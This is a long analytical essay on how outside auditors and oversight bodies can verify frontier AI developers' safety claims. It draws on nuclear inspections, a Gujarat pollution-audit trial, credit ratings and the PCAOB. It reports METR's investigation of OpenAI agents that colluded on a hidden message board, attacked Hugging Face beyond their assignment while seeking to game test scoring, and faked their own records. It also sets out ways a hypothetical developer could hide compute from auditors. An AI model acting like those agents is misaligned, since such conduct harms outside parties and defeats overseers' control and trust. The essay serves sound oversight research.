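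The gap may have an innocent cause, such as a failed job that nobody logged. Nuclear accountants call such a gap "material unaccounted for" and expect some in any large plant, because measurements are never exact. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kilograms a year within the margin of error, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Harrow's auditor has the same problem. If the usage records are accurate to within 2 per cent, the error could be as large as 8.7 million chip-hours, which is enough to train a model above the European threshold. The auditor can therefore sign a statement that Harrow trained no other model above a certain size, but can't rule out smaller ones.

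To avoid leaving a gap, Harrow could enter the secret run under "experiments and tests", where its 14.4 million chip-hours would make up about a fifth of the total. The auditor would then find it only by opening some of those jobs, perhaps chosen at random. Calling the chips idle would be riskier, because a working chip draws far more power than an idle one and the electricity company has its own meter.

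Harrow could also use chips that are not on the list. To test the list, the auditor has to start from records that Harrow did not write, such as chip makers' invoices, data-centre leases and contracts with cloud companies. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, renting 14.4 million chip-hours would cost about $29 million, and Harrow's accountants would have to record that payment somewhere. If another company lent Harrow the chips for free, there would be no payment to find.

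Inspectors depend on people to find dangerous work that takes too little computing to show up in a balance like Harrow's. Training a model to ignore its safeguards, for example, can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to build the model.

### Interviews and surprise visits

A large training run needs people to book the chips, prepare the data, replace broken machines and pay the bills. Most of them will never read the safety report, so they have no reason to make their account agree with it. An auditor can ask each of them separately what the largest computing job was in a given month. If the data-centre manager mentions one that the head of research left out, the developer has to explain the omission.

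Interviews can also reveal things that nobody wrote down, such as a worry raised in a meeting or a test that staff abandoned after a bad first result. They work much better if the auditor chooses the interviewees from the payroll, across several departments, and no manager sits in. If Harrow chooses them, the auditor may meet ten people who know nothing about what the report left out. Even a large number of interviews can miss a secret that only a small team shares if the auditor talks to nobody on that team.

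Surprise visits leave less time to remove evidence. In 2003 Iran delayed the IAEA's sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, while it refurbished the building. The inspectors' samples still showed particles of enriched uranium. Harrow could remove evidence much more thoroughly, since stopping a job takes seconds and deleting its files doesn't take much longer. But it couldn't move 10,000 chips overnight. An inspector who arrives unannounced can count the machines against Harrow's list and ask what each group of machines is running at that moment. The next day, the inspector can check whether the answers match the tamper-evident log.

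### Comparing the internal report with the public one

The easiest way to find an omission is to read the document the developer cut it from. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version lacked, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. In an earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR also received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such a critique is especially useful because its writers know the company well and did not write it to reassure the public.

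The public and private versions of a report can differ without either being false. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was correct on its own best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

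#### METR's October review

METR's review of 20 October covered another part of the same August report, the section on misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a chain of eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe is low. It claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown and severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch or contain some other kinds of misalignment before they did catastrophic harm. The section mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed model listed as "Model 2". An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the models its own staff use, partly by checking records afterwards and partly by blocking certain actions.

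Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of this report. They did not have the kind of access to systems and staff that Anthropic announced for METR five days before they published. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR reworded and clarified some of the text and made an improvement to its method, but did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, but its reasoning differed from much of Anthropic's argument. It mainly credited the models' inability to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. That matters more with each new model, because limited capability only keeps the risk low temporarily.

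The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still doesn't know what the examples were, but it now knows that they made the monitoring look weaker to METR, which no one could have learned from the redacted report alone.

The review could find only what Anthropic had written down internally and then cut. If staff had also left an incident out of the internal report, METR would have had no way to notice the omission.

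#### An incident that Anthropic missed

Preparing material for an outside inspector also sometimes reveals things the developer itself overlooked. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

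Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The July statement was correct but incomplete, apparently through an honest mistake. Anthropic found the missing incident, but might not have done so that month without METR's request.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

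METR's August investigation of OpenAI was a different kind of inquiry because everyone already knew something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI invited outsiders to work out what the agents had been doing and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

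METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI proposed the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. California's suit over the same attack is largely about OpenAI's oversight, which was outside METR's remit.

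#### How they worked

Three people spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits, of which they had planned only the first, at the end of July. They could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for it. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

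OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection would tend to leave out agents that read about the attack and stayed away. In its second draft, the team pointed out the gaps. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board where the agents talked to one another. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The team also had the board's contents, more than 70,000 messages and files.

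The investigators had both sources, so they could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If 5 per cent of the messages had come from agents outside their collection, the sample would almost certainly have included at least one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they gave a lower estimate, a bit over 90 per cent, for their coverage of the agents' activity on the board.

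This is a test of completeness, and an auditor could use it on Harrow by tracing entries in the chip records back to test logs. It is good at catching careless omissions but would be weaker against a developer that had doctored both sources to match. OpenAI supplied both sources, and the investigators relied on its word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

The extra visits also helped the investigators correct mistakes. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects.

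#### What they found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of the unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored more than to steal the answers. Many had been set tasks that turned out to be impossible, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but they went ahead anyway.

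Outsiders could hardly have established any of this from public material. Hugging Face's logs might record the attack, but not what the agents wrote to each other beforehand.

#### What they could not establish

Some of the investigation's limits came from the evidence. The agents had tried to alter their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries they had successfully faked. All the fakes the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control over part of its systems to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have changed much, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check.

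There was also far too much to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

Because of its agreed scope, the investigation also did not show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. METR has argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to get the basic facts out first. Its investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower inquiries.

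OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the agreed outline of scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues report that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board have less reason to worry about this after a plane crash, because the airline can't keep them out.

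### Employees who report their employer

Employees are at a company all year, so they can notice things that inspectors miss in a visit of days or months. If Harrow were running an unlisted data centre, a technician who worked there would know more about it than any auditor, but might not report it if the personal consequences would be too severe.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, but it protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and send them monthly updates on how the company is responding.

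Critics call this too narrow, and the wording supports them. Harrow's technician, who looks after machines, is probably not covered, and neither is the accountant who noticed the $29 million. The people best placed to know about an undeclared model may well be outside the safety team, because a company that wanted to hide one would keep it from the safety team first.

The protection doesn't cover contractors either. All four incidents that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner, whose staff might well have been the first to notice the faulty set-up. The experts who advised California on frontier AI had already asked whether protection should extend to contractors.

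California's general whistleblower law narrows the gap by protecting any employee who reasonably believes that the employer has broken the law and reports it to the authorities. The technician could rely on that if he thought Harrow's public statements were illegal. But he would have to recognise a possible breach of a technical statute, and much of what worries AI researchers is dangerous but legal.

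Protection from dismissal also doesn't make up for a ruined career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is unlikely to tempt an engineer with valuable shares in the company. The same share of the $150 million that Harrow could owe in European Union fines would be $15 million to $45 million.

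Rewards that large would attract some false or exaggerated tips, and an oversight body would have to spend time on them. Still, a tip is much easier to check than a negative claim; for example, if somebody names a building, an inspector can go and look at it.

### Who may see the secrets?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help people misuse its models, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Inspectors need those details for compute accounting. A list of every large job Harrow ran in six months would show a competitor which ideas Harrow had tried and which had failed. An evaluator who works with several developers might also accidentally reveal confidential information.

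Under the "managed access" rules in the Additional Protocol, a state can cover equipment or keep nuclear inspectors away from sensitive details, as long as the inspectors can still find out whether anything undeclared is going on. Harrow could do much the same by giving auditors a secure room on its own premises and checking their notes for trade secrets before they leave.

Access can also come in stages. Harrow's auditor might begin with monthly totals of chip use. If 14.4 million chip-hours were unexplained, the auditor could ask for the list of jobs in the weeks with the gap, then for the logs of the few jobs that nobody could explain. Most of Harrow's research would stay private unless the auditor found a reason in the figures to look further.

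Anthropic's new arrangement with METR gives inspectors more access than a reading room would. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, though it had held one over the October review.

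A developer without a veto over a report can still redact evidence from it. Anthropic redacted most of the strongest material in METR's November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which prevents a company from concealing that it removed something. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a different expert might have read it differently.

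Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI investigation but was giving her own views, argues that the evidence about risk should itself be public, because nobody can develop safety standards based on "opaque judgment". She is right that other researchers can't correct what they can't see. But full publication would reveal the secrets that developers most want to protect, as well as some that they should protect. For claim (c), a private check and a public conclusion may be enough, since whether Harrow trained another large model is a fairly simple factual question. The case for publishing evidence is stronger where the conclusion depends on judgement, as it did in METR's October review.

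Sometimes a developer will refuse an inspection. When North Korea turned down a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993, the IAEA's board found that it had broken its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, but did not conclude that it had a bomb. If a developer's refusal is unjustified, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, which lawyers call an adverse inference.

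How much an auditor can infer from a refusal depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose that out of 1,000 developers, 50 are hiding a model, and 40 of those refuse to show their job lists. If 190 of the 950 honest developers also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, a developer that refuses has only a 17 per cent chance of hiding a model. The auditor should then report only that it could not confirm claim (c). If a secure room removes most of the honest reasons for refusing, so that only 19 honest developers refuse along with the same 40, the chance rises to 68 per cent.

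## What keeps the auditors honest?

An auditor who finds a hidden model or a false score still has to be willing to report it. Suppose a firm earns $3 million a year from auditing Harrow and discovers that the true score on the intrusion test was 61 per cent, not the 31 per cent Harrow published. If the firm reports this, Harrow can hire another auditor next year, and other developers will hear about it. If it accepts some excuse for the lower figure, it keeps the client and probably nobody finds out. Harrow doesn't have to offer a bribe, and the auditor may not notice that it wanted to believe the excuse.

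Auditors who take no money from developers can face a similar choice, because they still need access. Developers take part in most AI evaluations voluntarily and negotiate the terms in private. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who hope to see the next model may feel pressure to soften their criticism of this one. When Buck, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, wrote a LessWrong post about the kinds of outside risk assessment, one reader compared evaluators to someone whose sibling tells them everything. If the sibling does something terrible, that person can report it and lose the sibling's trust, or keep quiet and share the blame. Buck answered that Redwood mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. The problem is harder to avoid for an evaluator whose main work requires a desk inside Anthropic.

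The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts for years. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The total was under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston office that handled the account. Most AI evaluators are much smaller than Andersen was, so a single developer can account for a larger share of their revenue.

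### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant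 would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them. The plants even asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody followed them up.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

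1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

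Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, to see how far those auditors' reports were from the truth.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Chimney-dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney-dust readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |

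Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for chimney dust, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just below the limit because a very clean result might have looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

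Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the share of readings reported as within the limits was 18 percentage points lower under the new one. The same firms reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them and whether anyone would check, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

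About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a fall of 28 per cent. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced those limits. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases, but it did so in under 10 per cent of cases where the plant was less than 50 per cent over. Honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that faced serious consequences. An honest audit might not change much at Harrow if the worst it risks is SB 53's $1 million fine.

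Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and yields $7,300 in benefits. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

### Would it work for AI developers?

The trial tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses. They expect the changes to work much better together. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks would achieve less if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor. A government that copied only the central pool shouldn't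 expect an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

Random assignment works less well in a small market. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, whereas perhaps three organisations could audit a frontier developer thoroughly. Harrow would get the most lenient of the three about one year in three, and all three would know they would audit Harrow again. Assignment would still stop Harrow from dismissing an auditor for an unfavourable report, which is probably the larger benefit.

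Back-checks also need to be more frequent when each auditor does few audits. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has a one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one of the 15 is back-checked is 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96 per cent. For an AI auditor with two clients, it is 1 − 0.8^2, or 36 per cent. An AI oversight body would do better to re-check part of every audit.

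It could do that for claims like Harrow's test score, because a second team can run the intrusion test again, as a second engineer can measure the same chimney. A judgement that Harrow's safeguards are adequate is harder to re-check. If two teams disagree, there may be no correct answer to show which was wrong, and a bonus for accuracy would reward whichever team agreed with the checkers. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence about auditors who measure things, but weaker evidence about those who mostly give opinions.

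New auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in industries where this matters, such as financial auditing. A single fixed term of three years might suit AI, because the auditor would have time to learn Harrow's systems and could not win a second term by pleasing Harrow.

One advantage of a small market is that everyone will hear about a dishonest audit, so an auditor with a valuable reputation should be more careful to protect it. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument, but say recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough, even in very concentrated markets.

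### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, three credit rating agencies issued most of the ratings that investors used to judge how safe a bond was, and the bond's seller usually paid for the rating. A seller could approach several agencies and hire the one that promised the best grade. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

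Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest the payments influenced the agencies' ratings, though the agencies may also have misunderstood the housing market, as many people did. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency, one that produced ratings for clients and another that monitored those ratings internally. The monitoring team judged a complicated type of mortgage investment more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so the agency could have given clients more accurate ratings than it did. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

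In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An agency's fee then depended less on giving the rating the seller wanted, but the seller could still choose the agency.

### US audit oversight after Enron

Congress responded to Enron by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms, though companies still choose and pay those firms. A levy on public companies and brokers provides $306 million of the PCAOB's $362.1 million budget for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). Audit firms don't pay this levy, so they can't threaten to withhold it.

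The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and it has to publish a report on each inspection. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence for its opinion. The table shows this share for the four biggest firms. The 2025 figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), and the rest come from *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025).

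| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, Big Four |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms do worse. The PCAOB found 39 per cent of audits deficient in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. The figure for brokerage audits was 66 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

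These figures look worse than they are, because inspectors mostly pick audits that seem risky. The PCAOB (2026) also cautions in its report on KPMG that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Even so, more than 20 years after Enron, inspectors were still finding that the world's best-known audit firms had done too little work on about one in five of the audits inspected. Inspection has not made auditors reliable, but without it outsiders wouldn't have known how often audits fell short.

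#### The improvement in 2025

The fall from 20 to 8 per cent may reflect better audits or weaker inspections. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better audits explain it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that the rate would have been 14 or 17 per cent if earlier trends had continued, and puts the odds that the fall was due to chance at one in 14,000. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the inspectors may have changed which audits they picked or how strictly they judged them.

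Ernst & Young improved most, from 28 per cent to 5. It told Ho and Flook that this was the direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer points out that the PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but none for this one. He also noticed that all four firms' reports had carried the same date a year earlier, whereas this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. He thinks the most likely reason is that firms objected to some findings and that either the board or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it, stepped in.

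Kramer has some political grounds for suspicion. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate took that part out. The SEC then removed four of the board's five members and cut its budget, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair and his chief of staff both used to work at Ernst & Young, as did the SEC's chief accountant. Kramer doesn't know whether they stayed out of decisions about their old firm, and he admits his explanation is speculative. Elsewhere, audits seem to be getting worse. Regulators in many countries found problems in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026), although their inspection methods differ.

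The PCAOB is still active. In November it created five specialist enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Its 2027 budget is $350 million, only about 3 per cent less than this year's (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). But it has also moved to close its office for investors' interests, as Cohn (2026) reported in August in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop the requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

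Outsiders can't settle the argument, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. They can't tell from a clean inspection report whether the regulator was strict or lenient, just as they can't tell from Harrow's 31 per cent figure whether it is true. An AI oversight body could reduce this problem by publishing how many findings it dropped between the draft and the final report, and why.

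### Tests of credibility

These cases suggest eight questions to ask about an oversight body and the auditors it supervises. For each question, the table gives the main evidence and shows how private AI evaluators did in December 2026.

| Test | Main evidence | Private AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone other than the developer assign the auditor? | Gujarat trial, as part of the package | No, developers invite them |
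| Does the money come from someone else? | Gujarat trial; credit ratings | Sometimes |
| Do people wait before moving between auditor and developer? | Suspicion over the PCAOB's new leaders; no trial | No binding rule |
| Is the auditor barred from consulting for the developer? | Enron | No binding rule |
| Can the auditor publish without permission? | METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly, and only by agreement |
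| Does anyone re-check the audits? | Gujarat trial; PCAOB inspections | Not routinely |
| Can anyone punish a bad auditor or developer? | Gujarat's worst polluters | The evaluators can't, and nobody licenses them |
| Is the body safe from removal by politicians and by industry? | The PCAOB since 2025 | Developers can withdraw access |

The evidence for cooling-off periods is the weakest. Since the Enron scandal, a US audit firm has been barred from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for AI in both directions, to keep auditors from being lenient with a future employer and former employees from soon judging old colleagues. This would be a heavy burden on a field that they estimate at a few hundred full-time people, many of whom learned the work at a developer.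 A sensible compromise would be to bar people from auditing their former employer for a year or two but let them audit its competitors.

Consulting is easier to rule out. An evaluator that helps Harrow design its safeguards and later certifies them is judging its own work, even if it is honest. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

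The right to publish doesn't help much if the developer can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November study. It might be better to let someone other than the developer, such as the oversight body, decide whether each redaction protects a real secret.

Punishing auditors is difficult when there are few of them. Andersen collapsed in 2002, which left only four big accounting firms. When prosecutors found in 2005 that KPMG had sold fraudulent tax shelters, they settled for $456 million instead of indicting the firm, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, an oversight body will be just as reluctant to bar one. Fines, repeat audits and bans on individual auditors would be more believable threats.

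The last test may be the hardest for an American body to pass. Congress allowed the SEC to dismiss PCAOB members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and in 2025 a new administration replaced nearly the whole board. The board's steady income from the levy did not prevent this. A private body chartered by several states or countries would be harder for one government to take over, but it would also have less power to make developers co-operate.

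### Who else could pay?

AI evaluators mostly live on donations and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues say that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, there is a serious risk that they will end up approving everything. They list several alternatives:

- **Insurers** could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a developer's risks.
- **A regulator** could collect money into a pool and pay auditors from it, roughly as in Gujarat.
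- **Business customers** in sensitive fields such as medicine could pay for audits of the systems they use.
- **An industry-wide levy** could fund audits through an industry body or an independent organisation.

They would also consider mixtures of these. They are most interested in insurers and regulators, but they don't recommend any model yet because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives work.

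Insurers have a strong reason to want the truth, but only up to the limit of the policy. If Harrow has $1 billion of cover and its model helps cause a $1 trillion disaster, the insurer pays one-thousandth of the damage. It will want careful audits of the risk of common, moderate losses, but it has much less reason to pay for audits of the risk of very rare, very large ones, which most frontier AI laws mainly address. Insurers might also compete for Harrow's business by asking for easier audits.

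Customers would want honest audits too, but each hospital would prefer that another hospital paid for them. Hospitals would also have little interest in a model that Harrow uses only internally.

A pool run by a regulator has the best evidence behind it and need not be expensive. If ten developers with Harrow's turnover of $5 billion each paid 0.1 per cent, the pool would receive $50 million a year. For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. The weakness of a regulator's pool is that a government that controls it can shrink it, as the SEC did with the PCAOB's budget. An industry levy avoids that danger but gives the developers more influence. In either case, setting the levy in law for several years at a time would help.

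None of this money would make an auditor independent if Harrow still chose which firm received it.

### Why evaluators accept the present terms

METR, the best-documented of the private evaluators, took no fee for its work at OpenAI or Anthropic. It was more independent on payment than on assignment or publication, because it needed both companies' permission to work there and they could redact its evidence. The terms of other evaluations are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them, so readers couldn't check who had paid them or what they were free to say.

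The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers' fees. It also publishes more about its methods than most government evaluators. But it still depends on developers to let it test their models before release, and on ministers, who control its budget.

Evaluators have practical reasons for accepting these terms. As long as access depends on a developer's goodwill, an evaluator that insisted on passing all eight tests might have nothing to evaluate. Buck adds that developers will share more secrets with an assessor who uses them to reach a public conclusion without revealing them, and that they will also share more if the result doesn't make them look worse than a competitor. He describes METR's report on four developers as deliberately very hard to use for comparing them. This approach gives the public a better idea of the overall risk, but it puts less pressure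 on the worst company to improve.

The alternative is to assume the worst about anything a developer keeps secret, but this can make an assessment less credible to insiders. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the scores less credible to them, because they could see security measures that outsiders couldn't. An assessor can use harsh scores to encourage disclosure or make its best guess about the risk, but readers need to know which it is doing.

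These reasons will weaken once Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028, but the conflict of interest will remain because developers will still choose and pay their auditors.

### Who has to be convinced?

The public can understand who chose an auditor, who paid, and whether the developer could edit the report, even if it can't judge the auditor's methods. An oversight body that printed these facts at the top of every opinion would give most readers more useful information than a description of the tests would. It would also embarrass developers and auditors whose arrangements were too friendly.

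Rival companies want to be sure that the auditor won't pass their secrets to the next client, and that their competitors' audits are as strict as their own. If Harrow believes that another developer has a lenient auditor, it has a reason to look for one too. Random assignment and a common pool both help with this, because no company can buy a gentler audit than the others. Neither does much to stop leaks, so a developer might reasonably refuse to share a lead auditor with its closest competitor.

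Foreign governments are the hardest to satisfy. For years China refused to let PCAOB inspectors examine the work of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. The United States would not simply accept Chinese regulators' assurances, and in 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. China agreed to allow the inspections in 2022. The inspectors chose which audits to review, saw the complete files in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits.

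China would have the same doubts about an American body that certified American AI developers, especially if the US government could quickly replace its board. China would probably insist on sending its own inspectors, or on something like Cankaya's sealed room, with its own computers inside.

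## Can human overseers keep up, and how far can they rely on AI?

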